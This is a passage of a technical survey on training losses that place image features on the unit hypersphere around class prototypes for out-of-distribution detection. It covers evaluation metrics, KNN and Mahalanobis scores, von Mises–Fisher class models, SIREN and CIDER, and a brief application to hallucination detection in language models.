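# Prototype losses on the unit hypersphere for out-of-distribution detection

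## Detecting unknown inputs from features of unit length

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the classes a model learned in training. An image classifier with ten classes assigns one of them to every picture, even a house number or a patch of gravel, often with high confidence. An OOD detector flags such pictures so that a person can inspect them or the system can withhold its answer. Inputs that belong to the training classes are called in-distribution (ID) data.

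Many detectors compare a network's features for a new input with its features for the training images, and treat a large distance between them as a sign of an unknown class. How well this works depends on how training has arranged the features. Six training methods, SIREN, CIDER, DHE, PALM, APEX and PID, are designed to arrange them in ways that improve detection. They scale every feature vector to length one and gather each class around one or more reference directions, called prototypes. Most of them also push the prototypes of different classes apart.

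### A score, a threshold and two error measures

A detector needs a threshold $\lambda$ and a score $S(x)$ that is high for in-distribution (ID) inputs. It accepts $x$ as ID when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and otherwise rejects it as out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers usually set $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no knowledge of the OOD inputs.

Suppose a detector scores fifteen ID images at 0.80, four at 0.60 and one at 0.35. It scores five OOD images at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. A threshold of 0.60 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images (95%) as ID, along with one of the five OOD images. The false positive rate at this threshold, called FPR95, is 20%, and a lower value means better detection.

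AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so a higher AUROC is better. Twenty ID and five OOD images make 100 pairs. The fifteen ID images at 0.80 score higher in all 75 of their pairs, the four at 0.60 in 16 of 20, and the one at 0.35 in 2 of 5, so AUROC is 93%.

A small shift in scores near the threshold can change FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the score of the OOD image at 0.55 rose to 0.65, FPR95 would double to 40%, while AUROC would fall only from 93% to 89%.

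Papers also differ in which inputs they count as positives. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CIDER, counts ID inputs as positives, as in the example. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for the field, counts OOD inputs as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, the detector would have to catch all five OOD images and would wrongly reject five of the twenty ID images, a rate of 25%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 values from the two kinds of paper are not directly comparable.

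### From an image to a unit vector

The networks in question have two parts. An encoder $f$, typically a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 (convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers), turns an image into a long list of numbers, the penultimate features. A ResNet-18 yields 512 of them. A projection head $h$, a small network of one or two layers, then compresses this list, usually to 128 numbers, and a last step divides the result by its own length:

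$$z = \frac{h(f(x))}{\lVert h(f(x)) \rVert}$$

The image's embedding $z$ has length one, so it lies on the unit hypersphere, which is a circle in two dimensions and the surface of a ball in three. Scaling vectors to length one takes both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to (0.6, 0.8).

For two unit vectors $u$ and $v$, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. This cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Straight-line distance carries the same information, because

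$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta .$$

A list of neighbours sorted by distance is thus also sorted by angle, and authors switch between the two freely.

### Scoring by distance

Two scores recur in this literature. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed the KNN score. It stores the penultimate features of all training images, each scaled to length one. For a new input with scaled feature $v^*$, it sorts the stored features by distance and reads off how far away the $k$-th nearest one, $v_{(k)}$, lies:

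$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert v^* - v_{(k)} \rVert$$

The score is high where training images are dense, because the $k$-th nearest neighbour is close. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for a dataset with ten classes and $k = 200$ for one with a hundred. Computing the score requires no assumption about the shape of a class.

The Mahalanobis score does make one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Every class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far features typically stray from their class mean in each direction. The score is the negative scaled distance to the nearest mean:

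$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by how much class members typically vary in that direction. A deviation of 0.2 is unremarkable where the standard deviation is 0.2, but it is ten standard deviations where the standard deviation is 0.02. The Gaussian assumption is questionable, because the features of each class failed a normality test run by Sun and colleagues.

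The original detector of Lee and colleagues also added a small perturbation to the input and combined scores from several layers. With a network trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers as the unknowns, these additions raised the share of unknowns detected at the 95% threshold from 54.51% with the bare formula to 96.42% with the full detector. Later work mostly uses the last features alone, so "Mahalanobis" in a recent results table rarely refers to the full detector.

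Scaling a feature vector to length one discards its length, which may be useful for detection, since several groups have observed longer feature vectors for ID images than for OOD images. Sun and colleagues observed this too, but they give it as a reason to normalise. Two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so an ID image may be further from its neighbours than an OOD image is. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, they report that normalisation improved FPR95 by 61.05%, to 38.47%, which means that the unnormalised detector accepted almost every OOD image.

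In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) argue for normalisation without assuming that ID features are longer than OOD features, and show that this difference does not hold across networks in general. In one strong ImageNet model, feature lengths varied widely between and within classes, and the Mahalanobis score rated any image with a short feature vector as ID, whether or not it was. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so they went undetected. Normalising the features first lowered FPR95 consistently across 44 ImageNet models. These models were not trained with normalised features, so the result supports normalisation at test time but does not show what it does during training. Müller and Hein also cite two groups who train with normalised features but use the length of the raw vector as the detection score.

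### Prototypes and the loss they replace

A prototype is a unit vector that represents a class or part of one. The simplest way to get one is to average the embeddings of a class and rescale the result to unit length. Several methods treat the prototype as the mean direction of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the analogue of an isotropic Gaussian on the sphere.

An unknown input that falls between two classes is easier to detect when each class lies close to its prototype and the prototypes lie far apart. On a clock face, for example, cat images might fall near twelve o'clock and dog images near two, with their prototypes 60 degrees apart. A fox, which belongs to neither class, might land at one o'clock, 30 degrees from each prototype. If cat images scatter up to 25 degrees around their prototype, a threshold that separates the fox from an unusual cat must fall within a five-degree gap.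 If training shrinks the scatter to 10 degrees and moves the dogs to four o'clock, a fox halfway between the classes is 60 degrees from both prototypes, and the gap grows to 50 degrees. Ten prototypes spaced evenly on a circle are only 36 degrees from their neighbours, but in 128 dimensions ten prototypes can all be more than 90 degrees apart.

The example of cats, dogs and foxes comes from Ming and colleagues, who hold that unknown inputs lie between the known clusters. The argument depends on that premise, but an encoder trained on cats and dogs may not place foxes between them. If it places a fox in the dog cluster, moving that cluster farther away will not separate the fox from the dogs.

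Before prototypes, the usual choice for distance-based detection was the supervised contrastive loss, SupCon, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, designed for classification. It compares samples with samples. Each image in a batch enters twice, under two random alterations such as crops, and each altered copy $i$ takes a turn as the anchor. Let $A(i)$ be all other copies in the batch and $P(i)$ those among them with the anchor's label. The loss is

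$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon}} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

The loss rewards closeness to copies of the same class through its numerator and penalises closeness to everything else through its denominator. The temperature $\tau$, often 0.1, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between cosines. At $\tau = 0.1$, raising a cosine by 0.1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7.

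This sharpness limits how far SupCon drives classes apart. In a balanced batch from ten classes, with cosines of 0.9 within a class and 0.25 (about 75 degrees) between classes, the copies from the nine other classes supply little more than 1% of the denominator, so the loss almost stops pushing the classes further apart. Ming and colleagues measured a similar angle in actual training on CIFAR-10. The class prototypes of a SupCon network were 75.50 degrees apart on average, compared with 67.17 degrees after training with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

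All these losses act on the output of the projection head, but detectors often compute the score one layer earlier, from the penultimate features. Khosla and colleagues discard the head after training. Sun and colleagues compared the two layers and found that penultimate features worked better on every set of unknown images they tried. They suggest this is probably because the head's much smaller output preserves less information. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024), the PALM paper, follows the same practice. A loss may therefore arrange 128-dimensional embeddings around prototypes while the detector measures distances among 512-dimensional features, which the loss shapes only indirectly. Neither the KNN score nor the Mahalanobis score uses the trained prototypes.

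### The usual test

Most experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data. Each contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. The unknown inputs commonly come from five other datasets: SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), Textures (surface patterns), and Places365, LSUN and iSUN (mostly scenes). Papers report FPR95 and AUROC for each of these five datasets, followed by the averages.

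Zhang and colleagues sort unknown datasets by difficulty into near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes. For CIFAR-10, they come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, because both datasets also show single objects such as bottles or apples. Far-OOD images differ in both content and low-level statistics. They come from SVHN, Textures, Places365 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their benchmark removes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlaps with the CIFAR classes. It also reserves separate unknown images for tuning, since some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same groups of datasets.

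Under this division, the five usual datasets test almost only far-OOD detection, and near-OOD detection is much harder. Sun and colleagues obtained an average FPR95 of 11.07% on the five datasets, using the KNN score and a SupCon network trained on CIFAR-10. The same network and score gave 38.83% with CIFAR-100 as the unknown dataset. A loss can do well on the five-dataset average while barely improving near-OOD detection.

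The choice of score also affects the results. On identical features from that network, the Mahalanobis score averaged 16.52%, more than five points worse than KNN. Ming and colleagues use KNN by default and Lu and colleagues use Mahalanobis, so comparing their headline results mixes the effect of the loss with that of the score.

### Tight classes and distant classes

Ming and colleagues measured how many degrees closer ID images are to their nearest class prototype than OOD images are. For SupCon on CIFAR-10, this gap averaged 29.86 degrees over five unknown datasets, with 37.70 degrees for SVHN and 23.90 for CIFAR-100. They consider the average too small for effective separation and propose a new loss to widen it. Their judgement is hard to reconcile with the low error rates that SupCon networks already reach on CIFAR-10. The case for a new loss is stronger on CIFAR-100, where SupCon with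 the KNN score still accepted 60.22% of unknown images in their experiments.

Their remedy combines two losses. A compactness loss pulls the embeddings of each class toward its prototype, and a dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Later methods have the same aims but pursue them differently. Lu and colleagues, for instance, give each class several prototypes because they argue that a class with varied members does not fit tightly around a single one.

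Both aims, tighter classes and greater distance between them, concern only the known classes. Training includes no unknown images, and a loss that pulls the features of dogs together may also pull in those of foxes. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether meeting these aims makes unknown inputs easier to detect. A fair experiment changes the loss and keeps the encoder, the score and the unknown datasets fixed.

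## Von Mises–Fisher class models and SIREN

SIREN, CIDER and several later methods derive their compactness loss from a probability model in which the embeddings of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution. The model determines the formula for the loss and provides an interpretation of the temperature. SIREN also derives a detection score from it. However, the loss does little to ensure that trained embeddings follow the vMF distribution.

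### From a density to a softmax

For a unit vector $z$ in $d$ dimensions, the vMF density with mean direction $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa \ge 0$ is

$$p(z;\mu,\kappa) = Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu^\top z), \qquad Z_d(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa^{d/2-1}}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\, I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)}$$

where $I_v$ is the modified Bessel function of the first kind of order $v$. The density depends only on the cosine $\mu^\top z$. At $\kappa = 0$ it is uniform over the sphere, and as $\kappa$ grows it gathers around $\mu$. The normaliser $Z_d(\kappa)$ keeps the total probability at one, which means that a higher density near $\mu$ requires a lower one elsewhere. In 16 dimensions, doubling $\kappa$ from 10 to 20 multiplies the density by about seven at a cosine of 0.8 and divides it by about seven at a cosine of 0.4.

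Now give each class $c$ its own mean direction $\mu_c$ and concentration $\kappa_c$, and suppose that all classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an embedding belongs to class $c$:

$$p(y=c \mid z) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa_c)\exp(\kappa_c\,\mu_c^\top z)}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa_j)\exp(\kappa_j\,\mu_j^\top z)}$$

If all classes share one $\kappa$, the normaliser is the same in every term and cancels. With $\tau = 1/\kappa$, what remains is a softmax over cosines:

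$$p(y=c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\mu_c^\top z/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)}$$

In CIDER, Ming and colleagues use the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct class, averaged over the training images, as the compactness loss. *MARVEL* (2026), which studies OOD detection with unbalanced classes, points out that this is also the loss of an ordinary classifier that compares cosines. The vMF derivation therefore has the same limits as such classifiers, including a single centre for each class. PALM later replaces this single centre with a mixture of several vMF distributions.

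### What the loss leaves open

Training maximises $p(y \mid z)$, the probability of the label given the embedding, but an OOD detector would ideally use $p(z)$, the density of the embeddings. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) treat this mismatch as the basic difficulty of detecting unknown inputs with a classifier.

An embedding can have a high probability of belonging to a class even where that class has a low density. Suppose an embedding has a cosine of 0.3 with the dog prototype and −0.2 with each of nine others. At $\tau = 0.1$, the softmax gives the dog class a probability of 94%, although the embedding is more than 70 degrees from every prototype. Under the same model, the density of the dog class is more than 500 times lower at this embedding than at one with a cosine of 0.93 with the dog prototype.

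The loss does not enforce the vMF shape either. It depends on an embedding only through its cosines with the prototypes, and ten prototypes span at most ten of the 128 dimensions. Embeddings can be rearranged in the remaining dimensions without changing the loss, as long as these cosines stay the same. For example, the dog images could form two tight clusters on opposite sides of the dog prototype, each 21 degrees away, and the loss would be the same as for an even ring at that angle. The two clusters would violate the vMF model, which requires a class to be symmetric around its mean direction.

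Burapacheep and Li obtain a density by assuming the vMF form. Their detection score, called INK, is the logarithm of the softmax denominator times the temperature:

$$S_{\text{INK}}(z) = \tau \log \sum_j \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)$$

Burapacheep and Li prove that this score equals $\tau \log p(z)$ plus a constant if every class follows a vMF distribution with the same $\kappa$ and all classes are equally common. The theorem does not show that a trained network's embeddings follow this model. They chose the score's temperature, 0.05, on validation data, which is a sensible way to tune a detector but does not estimate the class concentration $\kappa$.

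Other recent work uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution similarly. *MARGIN* (2026) applies it to finding vulnerabilities in code and describes it as a modelling prior and an inductive bias. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the class density from CIDER and INK for time series.

### Concentration in the loss and in the embeddings

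The relation $\kappa = 1/\tau$ allows a direct check, because each value of $\kappa$ implies a certain spread. Let $R$ be the length of a class's average embedding before any rescaling, which equals the mean cosine between the embeddings and their mean direction. The appendix to *SIREN* shows that the $\kappa$ that best fits the embeddings satisfies

$$\frac{I_{d/2}(\kappa)}{I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)} = R$$

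No closed formula solves this equation for $\kappa$, but a standard approximation comes close:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{R\,(d - R^2)}{1 - R^2}$$

The figures below are calculated from these two formulas and are not published measurements. Ming and colleagues train with $\tau = 0.1$ in 128 dimensions, so the nominal concentration $\kappa$ is 10. At that concentration, vectors from a vMF class have a mean cosine of 0.078 with the class's mean direction, or about 85.5 degrees. Vectors scattered uniformly over the same sphere have a mean cosine of zero with any fixed direction and a standard deviation of 0.088, so the embeddings of such a class would be nearly uniform.

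Trained embeddings are much more tightly clustered. On CIFAR-10 test images, Ming and colleagues report an average angle of 21.35 degrees between an embedding and its class prototype, a cosine of about 0.931. The approximation then gives $\hat\kappa \approx 890$, which is nearly 90 times the nominal value and equivalent to a temperature of about 0.0011.

The estimate of 890 is rough because a few images far from their prototype can change it greatly. If 5% of the images were at right angles to their prototype, the other 95% would need a mean cosine of 0.98 to produce the same average. The concentration of that 95% would be about 3,200, which, like 890, is far above 10.

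The mismatch arises because the loss keeps pulling an embedding toward its prototype until the softmax probability of the correct class is close to 1. Consider an embedding with a cosine of 0.078 to its own prototype, as the nominal model predicts, and zero to nine others. The correct class then has a probability of only 19%, so the pull continues. At a cosine of 0.93 to its own prototype and 0.04 to the others, the probability is about 99.9% and the pull has almost vanished. The temperature thus controls how tight a class becomes before the pull fades, but $1/\tau$ does not describe the resulting spread.

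The meaning of $\kappa$ also depends on the dimension, so the same value in two papers can describe classes with very different spreads. At $\kappa = 10$, the mean cosine is 0.49 in 16 dimensions, 0.15 in 64, and 0.08 in 128.

### Earlier vMF losses for classification

Researchers used vMF distributions for classification before using them for OOD detection. In *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021) trace the idea to a 2017 face verification classifier whose softmax terms are vMF densities. They object that this classifier and its successors give all classes one fixed concentration. Sharing one concentration conveniently makes the normaliser cancel, but it also makes the model less flexible.

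Scott and colleagues' own loss assigns a vMF distribution to every image. The direction of the network's raw output sets the mean direction and its length sets the concentration, so a short output vector indicates uncertainty. The class weights are also vMF variables. Training minimises an upper bound on the average classification loss over these distributions, which they estimate with ten random samples per image.

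With standard starting weights, the network failed to train because the Bessel ratio hardly changes when $\kappa$ is small and the gradients almost vanish. Scott and colleagues therefore scale the starting weights so that the ratio is 0.4 in any dimension, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 61 in 128 dimensions.

On CIFAR-100, the vMF loss was 69.94% accurate, compared with 69.21% for standard cross-entropy and 70.57% for a plain cosine softmax. Its main advantage was calibration: the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 7.9% for the vMF loss and 20.6% for cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, a correction fitted on validation data, the gap was 8.0% for the vMF loss and only 2.2% for cross-entropy. The experiments covered classification, calibration and image retrieval, so they do not show whether a vMF loss helps detect unknown classes.

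### How SIREN trains an object detector

*SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) brought the model to OOD detection for objects rather than whole images. An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. A detector for street scenes may draw a box around a deer and label it a pedestrian. SIREN scores each box separately, so the system can flag the deer and keep the correct detections around it.

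The method adds a small projection head to an existing detector. For each object, the head maps the detector's penultimate features to a unit vector $r$, with 16 dimensions in some experiments and 64 in others. The loss is the negative logarithm of the class posterior, averaged over $M$ objects:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SIREN}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{Z_d(\kappa_{y_i})\exp(\kappa_{y_i}\mu_{y_i}^\top r_i)}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa_j)\exp(\kappa_j\mu_j^\top r_i)}$$

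The network learns a separate concentration $\kappa$ for each class. The normalisers therefore differ between classes and stay in the loss. Without them, the network could raise a class's $\kappa$ to make that class more probable for every object on its side of the sphere.

A training step has three parts. SIREN first moves each prototype toward the new embeddings of its class by an exponential moving average and rescales it to length one:

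$$\mu_c \leftarrow \text{normalise}\big(\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\,r\big)$$

The update factor $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the prototype keeps 95% of its old value before rescaling. The method then computes the loss and adjusts the network and the concentrations by gradient descent. All concentrations start at 10. The full objective adds $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SIREN}}$, with a weight of 1.5, to the detector's usual losses for classifying objects and placing bounding boxes.

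Ming and colleagues state that SIREN has no dispersion loss, and indeed no term in its objective compares one prototype with another. The prototypes still separate somewhat, but indirectly, because the denominator of the loss pushes each embedding away from the prototypes of other classes and the prototypes follow the embeddings.

Learning $\kappa$ does not turn the loss into a density fit. Write $A_d(\kappa)$ for the mean cosine that a concentration implies, the Bessel ratio above. For an object of class $c$, the gradient of its loss is

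$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \kappa_c} = -\big(1 - p(c \mid r)\big)\big(\mu_c^\top r - A_d(\kappa_c)\big)$$

The second bracket raises $\kappa_c$ when the object lies closer to its prototype than the model predicts, as fitting a density would. The first bracket shrinks this correction as the classification improves, so an object that the network assigns to the right class with near certainty hardly affects $\kappa_c$, even if the class is far tighter than $\kappa_c$ implies.

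### The vMF score against nearest neighbours

SIREN can score a new object in two ways. The vMF score is the largest class density at the object's embedding $r'$:

$$S_{\text{vMF}} = \max_c\, Z_d(\kappa_c)\exp(\kappa_c\,\mu_c^\top r')$$

The score in *SIREN* is the largest class density, without division by the sum over classes, although Burapacheep and Li list it as the largest class posterior. An embedding far from every prototype therefore scores low even if one class is clearly the nearest. If all classes shared one $\kappa$, the score would rank objects by their cosine with the nearest prototype, and the value of $\kappa$ would not affect detection. As an alternative, Du and colleagues compute the KNN score on the same embeddings with $k = 10$.

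SIREN uses two training datasets. PASCAL-VOC has 20 classes of everyday objects and 16,551 training images, and BDD100K has ten classes of road users, traffic lights and signs in 69,853 images. The unknown objects came from MS-COCO and OpenImages images whose labels do not overlap with the training classes. Most experiments used Deformable-DETR, a transformer-based detector, and one set used Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional design. The table gives FPR95 (the share of unknown objects accepted) and AUROC, both in per cent, with MS-COCO as the unknown data.

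| Training and score | VOC, Deformable-DETR | BDD100K, Deformable-DETR | VOC, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector, Mahalanobis | 97.39 / 50.28 | 70.86 / 76.83 | 96.46 / 59.25 |
| Plain detector, KNN | 91.80 / 62.15 | 64.75 / 80.90 | 52.67 / 87.14 |
| SIREN, vMF score | 75.49 / 76.10 | 67.54 / 80.06 | 64.68 / 85.36 |
| SIREN, KNN | 64.77 / 78.23 | 53.97 / 86.56 | 47.45 / 89.67 |

SIREN with KNN is best in every column, and SIREN has little effect on ordinary detection accuracy. Mean average precision, the usual measure of how well a detector finds and classifies known objects, was 60.8 on VOC with SIREN and 60.6 without it. SIREN increased training time on VOC from 9.7 to 10.1 hours.

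The vMF score does less well. With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, it was slightly worse than KNN on a detector trained without the SIREN loss. If the embeddings closely followed the fitted vMF distributions, the vMF score should estimate their density at least as well as KNN does. The results therefore suggest that SIREN training helps even though the vMF distributions describe the resulting embeddings poorly. Du and colleagues credit KNN with greater flexibility.

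The size of SIREN's gain depends on the method it is compared with. Du and colleagues emphasise an improvement of 22.53 points in AUROC on VOC over OW-DETR, a method designed for detection transformers. Dismax, also in their comparison, reached 75.21%, about three points below SIREN. With Faster R-CNN, SIREN's FPR95 was 47.45%, almost the same as the 47.53% of VOS, which trains on artificial outliers and took about twice as long to train. The comparison with plain KNN does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the plain detector has no projection head and its score must use other features.

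Du and colleagues regard the learnable concentrations as the new element of their loss. With KNN on VOC, these gave an AUROC of 78.23%, compared with 77.67% for the best fixed value, $\kappa = 10$. Lowering the weight of the SIREN loss from 1.5 to 1.0 reduced AUROC more, to 77.28%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from pulling embeddings toward prototypes, which doesn't require a separate $\kappa$ for each class.

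The SIREN paper also tests the vMF score with concentrations estimated from the finished embeddings instead of the learned ones. AUROC on VOC falls from 76.10% to 73.03% with MS-COCO as the unknown data, and from 71.05% to 70.27% with OpenImages. The paper attributes the drop to imprecision in the estimate. This is doubtful because the standard approximation is accurate to about 1% in 16 dimensions. A more likely explanation is that the learned values reflect what helps the classifier, while the estimated values reflect the spread of the embeddings, and the two can differ.

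### Hidden states of language models

Several groups have since applied the same method to text instead of images. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses it to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers from a large language model. There are two classes, truthful and hallucinated, each with one prototype. The embedding is the language model's final-layer internal state at the last token of the answer, scaled to length one.

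Park and colleagues keep the language model fixed and train a single vector, which they add to the model's internal states at an earlier layer after it has produced the answer. The loss is the softmax over cosines with a shared $\kappa$ of 10, and the prototypes follow a moving average with an update factor of 0.99. Training begins with 32 labelled answers for the TruthfulQA question set and 64 for each of three others. The method then assigns provisional labels to unlabelled answers, adds the 128 with the most confident labels to the training data, and trains again.

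On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector reached an AUROC of 84.2% on TruthfulQA and 76.1% on NQ Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. HaloScope, an earlier method that also uses internal states but needs no labelled answers for training, reached 70.6% and 62.7%. A classifier trained on the unmodified internal states with labels for all answers reached 78.2% and 62.8%. The detector also used 100 question-answer pairs for validation, so the comparison slightly understates how much labelling it needs.

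The learned vector accounts for most of this performance. When Park and colleagues fitted the two prototypes to the unmodified states, AUROC on TruthfulQA was 52.2%, close to chance. Adding the vector raised it to 80.9%, and the provisional labels accounted for the rest. Training a standard fine-tuning adapter with the same procedure gave 83.6%, so the vector's main advantage is that it has about 4,000 parameters instead of 3.4 million.

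The absolute figures depend on how answers are judged true. The main experiments count an answer as truthful if it scores high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, the result for Llama on TruthfulQA fell to 75.1%, still above the fully supervised classifier's 70.7%.

The task also differs from OOD detection because training includes labelled examples of the hallucinations to be detected. The score is the posterior of the truthful class, and with two classes its ranking depends only on the difference between the two cosines. A concentration of 10 in roughly 4,000 dimensions would imply a mean cosine of about 0.0025, which is too small for compact clusters, so the concentration serves only as an inverse temperature. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) uses a similar design, with a steering vector and moving vMF prototypes, to distinguish machine-written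 from human-written text.

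## CIDER: one moving prototype per class and an explicit repulsion term

CIDER combines the compactness loss from the vMF model with a dispersion loss that explicitly pushes the prototypes apart. SIREN has no dispersion loss. Ming and colleagues call this repulsion the key to strong OOD detection. In their experiments it spreads the classes, but its effect on detection ranges from a large gain on one OOD dataset to a clear loss on another.

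### One training step

A batch contains 512 images. Like SupCon, CIDER makes two randomly augmented copies of each image, for a total of 1,024. The encoder and a two-layer projection head map each copy to a 128-dimensional embedding $z$ of unit length.

Each copy then updates its class prototype by the same moving-average rule as in SIREN. The default update factor $\alpha$ is 0.95, although the CIFAR-100 results below use 0.5. Because each copy triggers its own update and a CIFAR-10 class has about 100 copies in a batch, less than 1% of the old prototype remains after a single batch at $\alpha = 0.95$. Ming and colleagues considered averaging the embeddings of all training images instead, but recomputing that average frequently would slow training too much.

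With the updated prototypes, CIDER computes the compactness loss over the $N$ copies, where $y_i$ is the class of copy $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top \mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)}$$

The dispersion loss uses only the $C$ prototypes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i} \log\left(\frac{\sum_{j \ne i} \exp(\mu_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)}{C-1}\right)$$

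Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the projection head to reduce the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIDER}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$$

with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\lambda_c = 2$. Training lasts 500 epochs and starts at a learning rate of 0.5. Ming and colleagues took these settings from an earlier detector based on SupCon, so CIDER has no advantage from a longer schedule. After training, they fit a linear classifier to the normalised penultimate features to predict the class. For the KNN score, they use $k = 100$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 300$ for CIFAR-100.

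CIDER uses $\lambda_c = 2$ to give the two terms a similar size at the start of training. Suppose an untrained network sends all images in nearly the same direction, so that every cosine is close to 1. The dispersion loss is then close to $1/\tau = 10$, and with 100 classes the compactness loss is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, which $\lambda_c$ doubles to 9.2. This balance requires averaging the compactness loss over copies, as in the formula above. The paper's pseudocode sums over the batch instead, which would make the compactness term hundreds of times larger.

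### Which pairs attract and which repel

The compactness loss pulls each copy toward its own class's prototype and pushes it away from the prototypes of all other classes. It never compares two images directly. As in SIREN, the repulsion separates the classes somewhat even without a dispersion loss.

The repulsion fades as classification improves, however. Let $p_j$ be the softmax probability that a copy of class $c$ belongs to class $j$. The gradient of its loss is

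$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_c)\,\mu_c - \sum_{j \ne c} p_j\,\mu_j\Big]$$

The weights on the other prototypes add up to $1 - p_c$, so the repulsion almost vanishes once the network classifies the copy confidently. SupCon has the same limitation.

The dispersion loss repels prototypes from one another and attracts nothing. Its term for class $i$ has, up to the factor $1/C$, the gradient

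$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,\mu_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(\mu_i^\top\mu_k/\tau)}$$

These weights always add up to one, because the sum leaves out the class itself. The total repulsion weight therefore stays the same however well the network classifies its training images, and the prototypes settle only where pushes from different sides balance. The nearest prototypes push hardest. At $\tau = 0.1$, a prototype at a cosine of 0.5 has about 148 times the weight of one at a right angle, so the loss mainly separates classes that are still close together.

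CIDER updates its prototypes only by the moving average, not by gradient descent. The dispersion loss can therefore move a prototype only by changing the embeddings of that class's images, which are then averaged into the prototype.

CIDER also needs fewer comparisons than SupCon because it compares images with prototypes instead of with each other. On CIFAR-100, a batch of 1,024 copies requires 102,400 comparisons with prototypes, plus 4,950 between pairs of prototypes. SupCon compares each copy with the 1,023 others, which takes more than a million comparisons. Ming and colleagues expect the prototypes to make training less dependent on batch size, because they carry information about each class from one batch to the next. CIDER outperformed SupCon at every batch size they tried, and with a larger ResNet-50 encoder.

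*CIDER* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022), an early draft of the same paper, also added both CIDER terms to the SupCon loss. The combination detected unknown images better than SupCon alone at every batch size tested, but CIDER alone did best with batches of 512 to 1,024 images. The experiment added both terms together, so it cannot separate the effects of dispersion and compactness.

### The halfway point between two classes

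Like the clock-face example with the fox, the case for dispersion assumes that unknown inputs lie between known classes. On the arc that joins two prototypes at an angle $\theta$, the halfway point is $\theta/2$ from both, and every other point is closer to one of them. An unknown input on this arc is therefore at most $\theta/2$ from its nearest prototype, and moving the prototypes apart raises this limit. Among inputs equally far from both prototypes, the halfway point is the hardest to detect as unknown because it is the closest to them.

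To check whether training produces the intended geometry, Ming and colleagues define two measures. Dispersion is the average cosine between prototypes of different classes, and compactness is the average cosine between embeddings and their own prototype:

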